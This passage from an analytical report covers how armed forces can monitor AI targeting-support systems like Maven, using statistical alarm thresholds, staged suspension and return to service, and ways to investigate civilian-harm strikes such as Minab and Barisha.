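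Shabibi reasonably concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Bot Mutiny adds that the figures don't establish that Maven caused the increase either. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but Bot Mutiny's summary of the reply contains no figures to support this.

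A yes-or-no entry for each strike, showing whether AI had contributed to the nomination, would let researchers separate strikes that involved AI from those that didn't, but they would still have to compare similar strikes. If units used Maven mainly for moving vehicles in towns and relied on people alone for camps in the bush, the strikes with AI could harm more civilians even if the software made every one of them safer.

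## When should a pattern of errors stop the system?

An armed force that has measured its error rate still has to decide what to do when the rate rises or several errors look alike. Suspending its software after every mistake means hardly ever using it, but a force that waits for proof of a serious fault may kill more people in the meantime.

Kwik, a legal researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, proposes a procedure he calls iterative assessment. Reviewers would reassess whether the system is lawful as experience with it grows. Units would track its effect on civilians throughout its use, and commanders would change how they use it as soon as reports gave them reason to doubt it. Kwik offers this as best practice, not as a settled legal duty, and admits that little of it is new. Military doctrine already calls for much of it, but armed forces often lack the time or staff to do it.

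### How an old fault becomes a new risk

Countries that review the legality of new weapons sometimes repeat the review when a weapon or its use changes. Australia does so for modified weapons, and Britain does so when a system's use or capability changes. A 2023 US directive requires a new approval for an autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

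Kwik uses his two hypothetical cases to show what such rules miss. In the first, drones misread a local clothing pattern from one camera angle. Testers had tried them on typical regional clothing and found nothing wrong, but the drones kill several civilians in a month-long operation. In the second, a language model puts speed before accuracy when officers' prompts sound urgent. It is in use for a month before an outside organisation reports that many of the approved targets were civilians.

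Both faults were present from the first day. People learned more about the software, but neither it nor its surroundings changed, so a rule that reopens the review only after a modification would not apply. The drones attack on their own, so they are not decision support, but an image model that only nominates targets could have the same fault.

Kwik wants every approval to be provisional. Reviewers would state what they reasonably believe based on the evidence so far, keep collecting data after adoption instead of waiting for complaints, and put any new restriction into effect immediately.

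A force can also change how it uses a system without changing the software. Assaad and Dorsey argue that Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass a legal review, because the problem lies less in their design than in how the military uses them. If a review covers only the software, an army would have no reason to reopen it after lowering the cut-off score or giving analysts less time. Changes like these should also trigger a new review.

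### What Kwik's commanders should do

A platoon commander who sees one drone misidentify one civilian will probably treat it as a fluke. If he also gets reports from other platoons, he can see that the drones keep mistaking local civilians for targets. He still won't know what pattern or camera angle is involved in the errors, because finding that takes technical analysis.

Kwik describes three responses that would be reasonable at this point. A commander could stop using the drones, launch them only if extra surveillance finds no local civilians in the area, or keep them for defence against enemy attacks in places without civilians. Another commander guesses that clothing is the cause and launches the drones whenever nobody in sight is wearing the local dress. His guess is nearly right, but Kwik calls the decision unreasonable because the commander has no evidence for the guess. Until somebody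 finds the cause, a commander should act on the broadest plausible explanation, here that the fault has something to do with local civilians.

The wrong targets in the language model case shared no such obvious feature. Kwik thinks suspending the model would probably have been the only appropriate response, because there was no way to tell safe uses from dangerous ones.

If engineers then found the cause, the force could tell officers to avoid abbreviations and words such as "faster", and put the model back into use. Kwik is sceptical, because a model that responds to urgency may also respond to anger or desperation in ways nobody has tested. He would withdraw the model for extensive testing, and thinks reviewers could reasonably revoke its approval. He suggests that reviewers ban the drones from regions where people commonly wear such clothing. Either review would probably take longer than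 a month, so commanders must be able to act before it ends.

### Why units have to pool their reports

Suppose a force expects 1 percent of its approved nominations to be wrong, and a unit has 50 in a month, all of which someone later checks. The chance of no errors is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5 percent, and the chance of exactly one is 50 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁹, or 30.6 percent, so the chance of two or more is about 9 percent. A commander who sees two errors can't tell whether the system is getting worse or the errors are due to chance. Among twelve such units, the chance that at least one has two or more errors in a normal month is about two in three.

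Together, the twelve units have 600 nominations and should expect 6 errors. Chance alone would produce 15 or more only about 0.1 percent of the time, so a count of 15 would be hard to dismiss. Yet 15 errors average barely more than one per unit, so quite possibly no commander noticed anything odd.

Kwik's approach draws on Bayesian reasoning, which revises a probability as evidence comes in. Suppose reviewers start out 95 percent confident that the true error rate is 1 percent, with a 5 percent suspicion that it is 2.5 percent, so the odds on the higher rate are 1 to 19. Finding 15 errors in 600 is about 123 times more likely at the higher rate, which changes the odds to 123 to 19. The reviewers' belief in the higher rate therefore rises from 5 percent to roughly 87 percent, even though the software hasn't changed.

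Pooling error reports from different units works only if the units define an error in the same way, record the software version and don't count the same strike twice. The results also have to go back to every unit with the same software. Kwik argues that a commander must act even if his own drones have never failed, since they run the same algorithm as the drones that failed.

He also notes that without such reports, nobody can fairly call a commander's inaction unreasonable. This gives commanders a reason not to ask for reports, so the pooled results should reach them automatically.

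### Control charts and the price of a false alarm

A control chart shows whether errors are rising over time. The American statistician Walter Shewhart devised it in the 1920s for factory production. Staff plot the number of errors in each period and draw a line at the highest number they would normally expect by chance. The usual limit is three standard deviations above the average:

limit = np + 3√(np(1 − p))

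Here n is the number of cases checked and p is the normal error rate. For 600 cases and a rate of 1 percent, the limit is 6 + 3 × 2.44, or 13.3, so 14 errors raise an alarm. If the limit were two standard deviations instead of three, 11 errors would raise an alarm. The table compares the two limits.

| Alarm at | False alarms while the rate is still 1% | Average time to an alarm once the rate is 2% |
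|---|---|---|
| 14 errors | One in about 290 months | 3.2 months |
| 11 errors | One in about 24 months | 1.5 months |

At 2 percent there are 6 extra errors a month, so the higher limit lets through about 10 more wrong approvals before anyone reacts, but it reduces false alarms from one every two years to one every 24. That seems a poor trade if an alarm only leads to a closer look, though it might be a fair one if an alarm means withdrawing the software from a unit under attack. A force can use both limits, the lower one for minor responses and the higher one for more disruptive ones.

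People who monitor medical AI face the same choice. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues that they should use methods with explicit guarantees on their rates of false alarms and missed faults. It cites a review in which only 9 percent of AI health tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

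Several moderately bad months in a row can also reveal a fault, even if none of them crosses the limit. The British statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum chart for this in 1954. Each month, staff add the number of errors minus an allowance, here 9, to a running total that never falls below zero. Counts of 11, 12, 10 and 13 all stay under the limit of 14, but the running total goes from 2 to 5 to 6 to 10. An alarm set at 10 would go off in the fourth month.

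Either chart needs the findings from a random sample of checked cases, not just reports of harm. Staff should also plot each error in the month of the nomination, not the month it was discovered. The latest months will then look too good until the findings arrive. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, make a related suggestion for AI systems in general. Because the correct answers may come late or never, they suggest that auditors estimate the risk that a system has broken a limit, including the uncertainty, instead of relying on a single score.

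### Finding out where the errors are

Fifteen errors in 600 nominations can reflect a general decline or a problem confined to certain conditions. If 540 of the nominations came from open country and included 5 errors, while 60 came from orchards and included 10, the error rate is 0.9 percent in open country, which is normal, and almost 17 percent in orchards. The force can stop using the software in orchards and keep using it elsewhere. Breakdowns by sensor, target type and software version work the same way.

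In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in the desert. They also warn that repeatedly tuning a model for one setting can make it worse in others, including places that its training data covered. A fix that works in one war zone therefore needs testing for the others before it goes to every unit.

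The overall error rate can also rise without any new fault in the software. If the software errs in 1 percent of cases in open country and 5 percent in towns, and the share of nominations from towns grows from a tenth to a half, the overall rate rises from 1.4 to 3 percent. The people in those towns are in more danger, so the force has good reason to add checks there.

The more ways a team divides the data, the more false patterns it will find. Four kinds of terrain, three sensors, five target types and two software versions make 120 combinations. If each has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in a given month, the team should expect about one false alarm a month. The team should choose a few breakdowns in advance and test any other cluster of errors against the next month's data. If the cluster involves civilian deaths, the force should restrict use of the system in those conditions while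 it waits for that data.

### Five responses, from a warning to suspension

The response depends on how strong the evidence is and how much anyone knows about the cause. The conditions in this table are illustrative, not taken from any military's rules.

| Response | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to users | A few similar errors, cause unknown | Relies on tired staff to remember it |
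| Extra check | Errors reach the lower alarm limit | Fails if the second reviewer uses the same bad source |
| Restricted use | Errors cluster in one terrain, sensor or target type | Misses faults outside the cluster |
| Return to an earlier version | Errors began after an update | Useless for a fault that was always there |
| Suspension | Errors reach the upper limit, or are serious and nobody can say which uses are safe | Sends staff back to slower methods that also produce errors |

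Going back to an earlier version would not have helped in either of Kwik's cases. The older version may also lack fixes for other faults, so somebody has to test it against current conditions.

A single error can be enough to stop the system if investigators understand how it happened and see that it could easily happen again. In the drilling-yard case, the misleading date on the display affected every other entry in the copied database, so a force would be misusing statistics if it waited for 14 such errors before correcting the display.

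Suspending the system has drawbacks that a commander should estimate beforehand. Suppose the software and its reviewers approve 600 targets a month, 12 of them wrong. Without the software, the staff approve only 200, 6 of them wrong. Their error rate is higher, at 3 percent instead of 2, but they approve half as many wrong targets. They also approve far fewer correct targets, and those left unapproved could kill civilians or the staff's own soldiers. The result also depends on whether the staff can still do the work by hand, so units should practise it regularly.

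Whoever has the power to suspend the system should agree before deployment on the error limits that would trigger a suspension, because during a battle there will nearly always be a reason to delay.

An order to restrict or suspend the system has to reach the engineers, the legal reviewers and other units using the same version. Staff handling targets that the software has already nominated need to hear of it most urgently, because otherwise an aircraft may attack a target nominated before the suspension.

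### What a return to service requires

Vadlamani and colleagues note that people who correct a deployed model have too little time to retrain it fully. The first repair will often be a filter, a new instruction or a higher threshold, any of which can hide a fault without removing it.

Before the software returns to use, engineers should be able to reproduce the fault reliably and show that it disappears after the repair. They need to test the repair on the cases that went wrong and on new ones of the same kind, because it may work only on the known cases. Then they have to rerun the older tests in case the repair has broken something else.

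Next, the force can run the software on live data without anyone acting on its output, which engineers call shadow mode. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of its nominations are wrong, checkers must review about 300 in a row without finding an error, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. Software with a true error rate of 0.5 percent would pass this test only about one time in five. The force can allow a few errors if it checks more nominations. It can also bring the software back in stages, for instance by starting with vehicles in open country and having a second reviewer check every nomination.

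All this takes time, as the political theorist Schwarz (2024) points out in *The (im)possibility of responsible military AI governance*. She cites a suggestion that drone systems need updates every six to 12 weeks to remain effective, and expects more complex AI systems to need them more often. At the four hours per case assumed earlier, 300 checks would keep five analysts busy for six weeks, by which time the next update may be due. Schwarz concludes that a force must be prepared not to use a system it hasn't tested properly.

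### The Pentagon's toolkit and NIST's six categories

The US Department of Defense covers some of this in its 2023 Responsible AI Toolkit. According to the part on systems in use, which appears in Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, project teams should watch for drift, changes in the operational setting, misuse, and the loss of skills among staff. They should have procedures to disengage, deactivate or roll back a system that behaves in unintended ways, and define when to retire it automatically. They should also report near misses to an incident repository that other projects can learn from.

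The toolkit's checklist also covers whether there is a plan to update assessments when "new risks have emerged". This would cover the fault in Kwik's drones, which existed before anyone discovered it. The checklist also quotes the US directive on autonomous weapons, which lists only changes to the system, its use or its surroundings as triggers.

The toolkit calls for a procedure to shut the system down, but does not specify how many errors of which kind should trigger it. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced a hypothetical AI project through the Pentagon's planning rules for buying software and found weak or absent guidance on when to retrain a model and how to manage a decline in its performance. The toolkit and similar documents fill some of the gaps, but they only supplement the main instructions, so each project office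 interprets them in its own way.

In March 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, published a wider survey, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). It draws on 87 papers and three workshops, one of them for federal agencies including the Pentagon, and sorts monitoring into six categories. NIST didn't design the categories for targeting, so the last column gives targeting examples.

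| Category | What it measures | Warning sign in targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | More wrong nominations in orchards |
| Operational | Whether its infrastructure runs consistently | A sensor feed that drops out unnoticed |
| Human factors | How people and the system work together | Reviewers who catch fewer errors as the pace rises |
| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | Launchers disguised as drilling rigs |
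| Compliance | Whether use follows laws and rules | Use in a region where reviewers have banned it |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | More civilian deaths across a whole campaign |

The categories are useful because similar errors can call for different responses. If reviewers are exhausted, returning to an earlier version of the software won't help. If someone is feeding the system false signals, retraining it on recent data could make things worse.

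The survey doesn't give a standard for when to stop a system either, so an armed force has to write its own thresholds. Workshop participants wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction, but many projects have no baseline from which to measure a deviation. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?", which Rao and colleagues list among the open questions.

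### Does learning from use accept early deaths?

Kwik's procedure relies on learning from failures, and in targeting a failure can mean that someone has died. He acknowledges this and doesn't claim to prevent the first accident. He compares repeated review with the way regulators certify drugs. The procedure is troubling because, unlike people in a drug trial, whom doctors watch for harm, the civilians under the drones haven't agreed to take part and may have no one monitoring what happens to them.

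Schwarz criticises the wider attitude behind such learning, arguing that investors are bringing Silicon Valley's habit of failing and trying again into defence. Because AI systems keep changing, she argues, people can see where the red lines should be only once a system is in use. By then, she writes, they are managing risk more than taking responsibility.

Kwik replies that even careful testing can't reveal every failure in advance. His procedure supplements testing and legal review, which are both still required. He also says that refusing to authorise a system is the most effective way to reduce its risk. But if a commander has good reason to deploy a system and it still fails, armed forces can try to prevent the second and third deaths, which they too often attribute to accident.

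This is a convincing argument against ignoring repeated failures, but it doesn't settle whether the force should have deployed the system. A promise to monitor the system could make the decision to deploy it too easy.

Unlike Kwik's drones, decision support gives people a chance to catch errors before anyone dies. Suppose engineers need five known errors to recognise a pattern, reviewers catch and report four in five wrong nominations, and 30 percent of wrong strikes lead to a report. If the force counts these near misses, it will have five cases after about six wrong nominations, about one of which will have led to a strike. If it counts only reports of harm, it will need about 17 wrong strikes to reach five cases. A force that fails to collect near misses therefore accepts avoidable deaths. Collecting them won't help with errors that every reviewer overlooks.

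*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would put the effort before deployment. It treats brittleness and opacity as design problems that operators can't solve, and argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. It recommends requiring developers to prove that they meet standards of robustness, oversight and explainability before they get a contract. Certification would help, especially if it required the logs and the off switch that monitoring depends on, but it would probably not have found the fault in Kwik's drones, which by his description had passed extensive tests.

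Some critics would keep AI out of targeting altogether. Schwarz makes many of the arguments for this, but she herself says only that militaries should be willing to do without AI where the risks exceed the benefits. She worries more that using such systems leads to using them more widely. Once a tool for finding targets is everywhere, users stop asking whether to use it and ask where else they could. The tool starts to "discover" suspects whom nobody was looking for. A control chart would not show this, because every nomination could be correct by the force's own definition while the number of people killed keeps growing.

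The main argument against a ban is that people also make terrible mistakes without AI, as in the 2021 Kabul strike, and that the software might save lives.

Monitoring is a better answer to the critics when a force can confirm a system's errors. A force can often find out within weeks whether a lorry carried rockets, but it may never find out whether a man the software scored as a militant was one. Without such findings, the chart stays flat however many errors the software makes. A promise to stop when errors mount is therefore worth very little for software that scores people, and the critics have a much stronger case for keeping such software out of targeting.

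## How should a harmful strike be investigated?

A control chart can show that errors are rising, but finding out why usually requires examining individual strikes. Investigators should work in a set order, because some evidence disappears within days and an early theory about the cause can limit what they look for. They should first preserve the records and establish whom the strike harmed. Next they should reconstruct what the system displayed and what people knew, replay the case on the same software, and test whether the strike would have happened without the AI output. They can assign causes, change practice and give the victims an answer only after completing these steps.

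### Preserving the records before anyone repairs the software

After a credible report of harm, the first order should be to stop all deletion. The order must cover the decision record and material that a targeting log may not hold, such as notes in other intelligence databases, data on the supplier's servers, and the training slides and contract clauses from which staff learned what the software would check. Someone outside the unit that carried out the strike should keep copies of this material.

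The version of the software in use at the time of a strike is easy to lose, because the supplier will want to repair it. After the February 2026 strike on the school in Minab, Iran, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to an unnamed person quoted in *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. The change was sensible, but the February version may be lost if nobody kept a copy.

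Evidence from the site disappears too. Weapons analysts identified missile fragments from Minab as parts of an American Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Without those fragments, it would have been harder to answer the Trump administration's early suggestion that Iran had hit its own school.

### How the US military decides whether it harmed civilians

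US commands follow the Department of Defense's *DoDI 3000.17* (2023), an instruction on preventing and responding to civilian harm that covers both secret and public operations. Commands must accept information about harm from the public, aid groups and international organisations, and provide a way to submit it online. Their own pilots and ground units also report harm. If the information indicates that a US operation may have killed or injured civilians, the command must promptly begin an assessment, unless it opens a formal investigation instead.

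When a strike damages only civilian property, each command sets its own criteria for whether to conduct an assessment. The mistaken bombing of an empty house may therefore never be assessed, even though it is as much an error for anyone monitoring an AI-DSS as the mistaken bombing of an occupied one.

The standard of proof is "more likely than not". A claim meets it if there is reason to believe that the operation harmed civilians and no stronger reason to believe that it didn't. Officers can accept a claim without any imagery, which matters because reviewers of older strikes in Iraq and Syria often had only seconds of video. The result should include the number of dead and injured, or a range, and an account of how the harm happened.

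This standard suits decisions about single claims, but adding up the accepted claims can give a misleading total. If officers judge ten claims to be 40 percent likely each, they will accept none, although about four are probably true. If they judge each to be 60 percent likely, they will accept all ten, although about four are probably false. An analyst who uses the assessments to calculate an error rate should ask for the estimated likelihoods as well as the verdicts.

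A finding of harm does not mean that anyone broke the law. Commands can open a separate investigation if an assessment leaves questions unanswered, if there may have been misconduct that criminal investigators would not handle, or if the case is especially complex or important. These conditions come from the *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) by the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

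The same annual report attributes 153 civilian deaths in 2025 to three air strikes in Yemen. The units interviewed no witnesses and visited none of the sites because the area was contested, so they relied on intelligence, imagery and public sources. For the strike near Saada, the table lists 68 dead and 47 injured, but the text below it lists 47 dead and 68 injured. Only the table's figures fit the overall total. The text's death count is 21 lower, which may be only a typing error.

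Two older cases show what more evidence can add. Assessors of a 2018 ground operation in Al Baghdadi, Iraq, had witness interviews and site visits, and found that the operation had killed eight civilians. US Africa Command had already acknowledged that an April 2018 strike near El Burr, Somalia, killed a woman and a child when civil society groups sent it new information. Staff could examine the old footage with new methods only because it had been kept for seven years. They also interviewed more people, and concluded in 2025 that the strike had killed a teenage boy as well.

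None of these entries mentions whether AI helped select the target. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* proposes that Congress require the Pentagon to disclose which targeting algorithms played a part in incidents of civilian harm, including those used only for decision support.

### What planners knew about the school in Minab

The basic facts of the Minab strike are fairly well established. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawks hit the school and its grounds. The Los Angeles Times reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian officials put the total at 168. Commercial satellite images show a wall between the school and the Revolutionary Guard base, separate entrances by 2017, and brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings in 2018.

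Early accounts disagree about the timing. A photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) mentions two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* quotes a munitions expert who thought that missiles had probably hit the school and the base almost simultaneously. Launch records could settle this. If the strikes were about 40 minutes apart, investigators should ask whether anyone looked at the effect of the first missile before the second arrived.

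The account of what went wrong is less certain because it comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. They told Bloomberg that the main targeting database still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An intelligence analyst had noticed and recorded the changes by 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to that database. Staff loaded the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day.

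The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise targets. In past wars, staff spent hours preparing target lists, but with Maven they did much of this work in minutes. The officials also said that some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

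Just Security mentioned bypassed warnings, but these may not include the 2019 note, which apparently never reached the targeting database. Both accounts could be true if there was more than one warning, but they point to different faults. A commander makes a bad decision by ignoring a warning, but may have no reason to doubt the target if the warning never arrives.

Investigators therefore need to find out what each person saw, when they saw it, what else they could have looked up, and what they believed the software had already checked. They can try searching for the 2019 note at an analyst's workstation. If an ordinary search doesn't bring it up, more careful reviewers would probably have missed it too.

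AI's part in the strike remains unknown. In March, Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) stated that the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a role. The officials' later remarks suggest that it did, but Maven contains maps, databases and ordinary workflow software as well as AI models. When a site "emerged" as a recommended target, a model may have ranked it, or planners may have picked it from a list in Maven. Nobody has said publicly whether an image model examined the building or a language model summarised its file. The false classification was apparently in the database before the site entered Maven, so the public evidence does not support calling this an AI targeting error, though it doesn't rule out that AI contributed.

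The Pentagon's inquiry could answer many of these questions. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a command investigation led by a general from outside Central Command. By September, officials were saying the report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the elections, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. News outlets had reported no release by early December 2026.

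### Replaying the case on the same software

Once investigators have the original version of the software, they can feed it the saved inputs and compare the result with the log. If the result differs, something is missing, perhaps a setting or a document that the software retrieved at the time, and they need to find it before they draw conclusions from the replay. If the software is a language model, they need to run the replay more than once.

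Next, investigators change one input at a time. In a replay of the Minab strike, they could run the software once with the 2019 note added to the target's file, once with a recent satellite image, and once with the site's classification corrected. If the software still recommends the site with the note in its file, connecting the two databases would not have been enough to prevent the recommendation. If adding the note makes the recommendation disappear, the missing connection becomes a much more likely cause.

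They should also run the case on the current version, although this won't show what the February version displayed. If Maven's new functions flag the school today, that would be encouraging for future use, but it might be weak evidence of how well they work on other sites, because engineers may have developed them with Minab in mind. A better test would use other sites that changed from military to civilian use, chosen by someone outside the company.

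A replay of the software also leaves out the people who used it.

### Would the strike have happened without the AI output?

In October 2019, US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, in north-western Syria. About 300 metres away, three farm labourers were driving home from an olive press. Maven detected their vehicle, which the human observers had missed because most of the surveillance was trained on the compound. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters struck the vehicle, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third man, Barakat, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

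The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR but never released the result, according to Shabibi. For more than six years, until Manson's book revealed Maven's role, no outsider could ask how the software's detection had affected the decision.

If this account is right, the attack might well not have happened without Maven, even though the software correctly detected a vehicle. The key question is why anyone took the people inside for a threat. The public account doesn't make clear whether Maven added a label such as "hostile" or the commander judged them hostile himself. An investigator who asked only whether the AI had made a mistake could answer no and overlook its role in the attack.

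In most cases the effect of the AI output is less obvious, and investigators can estimate it with an experiment. They give the case to some teams with the AI output and to others without it, mixed in with other cases so that nobody knows this one ended badly. Under certain assumptions, the probability that a team which approved the strike would not have done so without the output is:

P = (a − b) / a

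Here a is the share of teams that approve the strike after seeing the output, and b is the share that approve it without seeing the output. If 16 of 20 teams approve with it and 4 of 20 without it, a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, so P is 75 percent. With so few teams, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 90 percent. The formula assumes that the two groups of teams are alike and that seeing the output never makes a team less likely to approve. At Barisha, if nobody would have noticed the vehicle without Maven, b would be zero and P would be 100 percent.

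Investigators also have to decide what "without AI" means. At Minab, they could imagine that one recommendation was never made and everything else stayed the same. The planners might then have chosen the site anyway, since the Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on their list and the database still classified the school as one of its facilities. Or investigators could imagine a campaign without Maven, in which staff took hours over each list and perhaps prepared far fewer targets. Someone might then have had time to notice the playground, or the school might have been left off the first day's list. Maven's pace could therefore have contributed to the strike even if none of its models made an error.

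### Why "AI error" and "human error" can both be true

Investigators can sort causes into five types. The last column of the table reflects what officials told Bloomberg about Minab. The Pentagon has not confirmed their account.

| Type of fault | Question | Reported at Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Was the input false or outdated? | The database still listed a military facility |
| Model | Did the software draw a wrong conclusion from its input? | Nothing public |
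| Interface | Did the screen hide or misrepresent what the system held? | Nothing public |
| Human judgement | Did someone skip a check they could have made? | Some staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence |
| Command | Did orders, deadlines or staffing make checks unlikely? | Planning time was short, and no civilian harm specialist reviewed the site |

One strike can involve several of these faults, and fixing any one might have prevented it. In the drilling-yard case, a correct depot entry, an accurate date on the screen or an analyst who opened the source details might each have saved the two well drillers. If any one of these would definitely have stopped the strike, each of the three faults has a 100 percent share in causing it, and the shares add up to 300 percent. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether an error was 60 percent human and 40 percent AI.

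In the dispute about Maven, for example, Palantir could be right that its software worked as agreed, and the officials could also be right that staff relied on it too much. Two people familiar with the company's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but that users of tools like Maven often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract. If planners wrongly believed the software checked the age of its sources, that belief removed a safeguard. Retraining a model wouldn't correct the belief, and disciplining one analyst wouldn't correct it for everyone else. A plain notice on the screen, such as "age of source not checked", might correct it.

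Investigators should not assume that AI contributed to a strike without evidence. Just Security raises the possibility that an algorithm matched water jugs in a car to the pattern of a car bomb before the 2021 Kabul strike, but that strike reportedly did not use Maven. The official inquiry cited confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. People have this bias without software, although a label on a screen can strengthen it. The Pentagon kept the inquiry's report classified, so outsiders cannot check how investigators reached their conclusion.

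Blame depends on what each person could reasonably have done with the screen, time and orders they had, so a list of causes isn't enough to assign it. If most fresh teams given the same decision in an experiment also approve the strike, the original analyst was probably no more careless than her colleagues, and investigators should look harder at whoever designed the process.

### Reporting near misses without fear of punishment

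Near misses, such as a strike that a pilot called off when children appeared, are easier to investigate than strikes that caused harm. Nobody has died, investigators can interview a witness who did the right thing, and people have less reason to hide anything.

Maven's new functions have already detected some anomalies, according to Bloomberg's source. Investigators should treat each one as a possible near miss and find out how long the entry had been wrong, whether a person had approved it, and how many other targets relied on the same source.

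The 2019 note about Minab was in effect a hazard report that produced no result. A reporting system needs a named person who must respond to each report by a deadline and tell the sender the outcome. Otherwise people will conclude that reporting makes no difference.

In American civil aviation, pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report unsafe events to NASA since 1976, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. Pilots had been reluctant to report to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) because it could suspend their licences. The FAA now generally waives the penalty for someone who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

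Civil aviation follows a related principle. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, and any proceedings to assign blame must be separate. The US Air Force often holds two inquiries after a serious crash. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality, while a second board gathers evidence that the public, commanders and courts may use. Both can use the flight recorder data, but the second board must take its own witness statements.

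An armed force could copy this arrangement for AI-assisted strikes. The safety team and the disciplinary investigators would both receive the logs, video and messages. If an analyst told the safety team in confidence that she had stopped opening source documents weeks earlier, the team could use her statement to change the workload. The disciplinary investigators could not use it against her, but they could still discover the habit from the logs.

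Leaving blame out of an inquiry does not guarantee that people learn from it. In March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. An official said the Army's investigation, which did not concern AI or targeting, sought facts rather than wrongdoing (WSOC-TV, *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*). The report concluded that the Army had made every effort to prevent deaths, although some soldiers had described poor security in sworn statements. It also offered little analysis of what to improve, according to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). One wounded officer asked for an outside inquiry.

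### When candour conflicts with criminal justice

The comparison with aviation has limits. A pilot who makes a serious mistake may die with the passengers, which gives crews a strong reason to care about safety. A targeting analyst does not face that danger, and the people killed by her mistake are usually not represented in the inquiry. Killing civilians in war can also be a crime, while most air accidents are not.

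Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that, in the case of Minab, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission concluded that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that the strike "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". The UN finding is not a criminal conviction, and the White House responded by attacking the record of the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports. But an armed force could hardly respond to such a finding by promising immunity to everyone involved if they speak frankly.

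The threat of prosecution can keep the facts hidden. A commander may avoid asking for a safety review if its results could send him to prison, and an analyst may say that she remembers nothing. The same problem could then harm more people.

A reasonable compromise is to strongly protect near-miss reports, where nobody has died and the information is far more useful than any punishment. After a fatal strike, confidentiality should cover only what people tell the safety team, and no promise should protect anyone who acted deliberately or recklessly. Criminal investigators should get the original records and conduct their own interviews. Someone outside the chain of command should decide whether to refer a case to them.

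Under this compromise, a confidential statement will sometimes be the only proof of a crime, and the force must then either break its promise or let a guilty person go. Aviation rules allow authorities to release such statements if the need outweighs the harm to future investigations, but every release makes the next witness more cautious. People also can't easily tell in advance whether a prosecutor will call their conduct reckless. Good logs make the conflict less severe because an inquiry that can learn more from recorded screens and times depends less on confessions.

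### Changing practice and answering the victims

An investigation should lead to changes that someone can check. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, an independent review by the research organisations RAND and CNA, treats assessments of harm as a way for the force to learn during operations. For each cause, the report should state who will fix it, by when, and what evidence would show that the fix works. For example, if planners believed that Maven checked old intelligence, the force could train them and then ask a random sample of them three months later what the software checks. Their answers would be stronger evidence than a new instruction that everyone has signed.

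The force should tell survivors and families whether it accepts responsibility, what it thought it was attacking, whether software contributed, and what has changed since. It can publish much of this in a short account that leaves out sensors and sources. Barakat has received no public explanation of how Maven's detection led to the attack that maimed him.

The US military can offer money after a harmful strike without admitting that it broke the law. In all three Yemen cases from 2025, it decided that such payments were not appropriate, and the published entries do not include a reason. *Defense Department Releases First-Ever Policy on Civilian Harm Mitigation* reports that when the Pentagon issued its instruction, a lawyer for 21 Iraqi families told InterAction that the families were still waiting for condolence payments.

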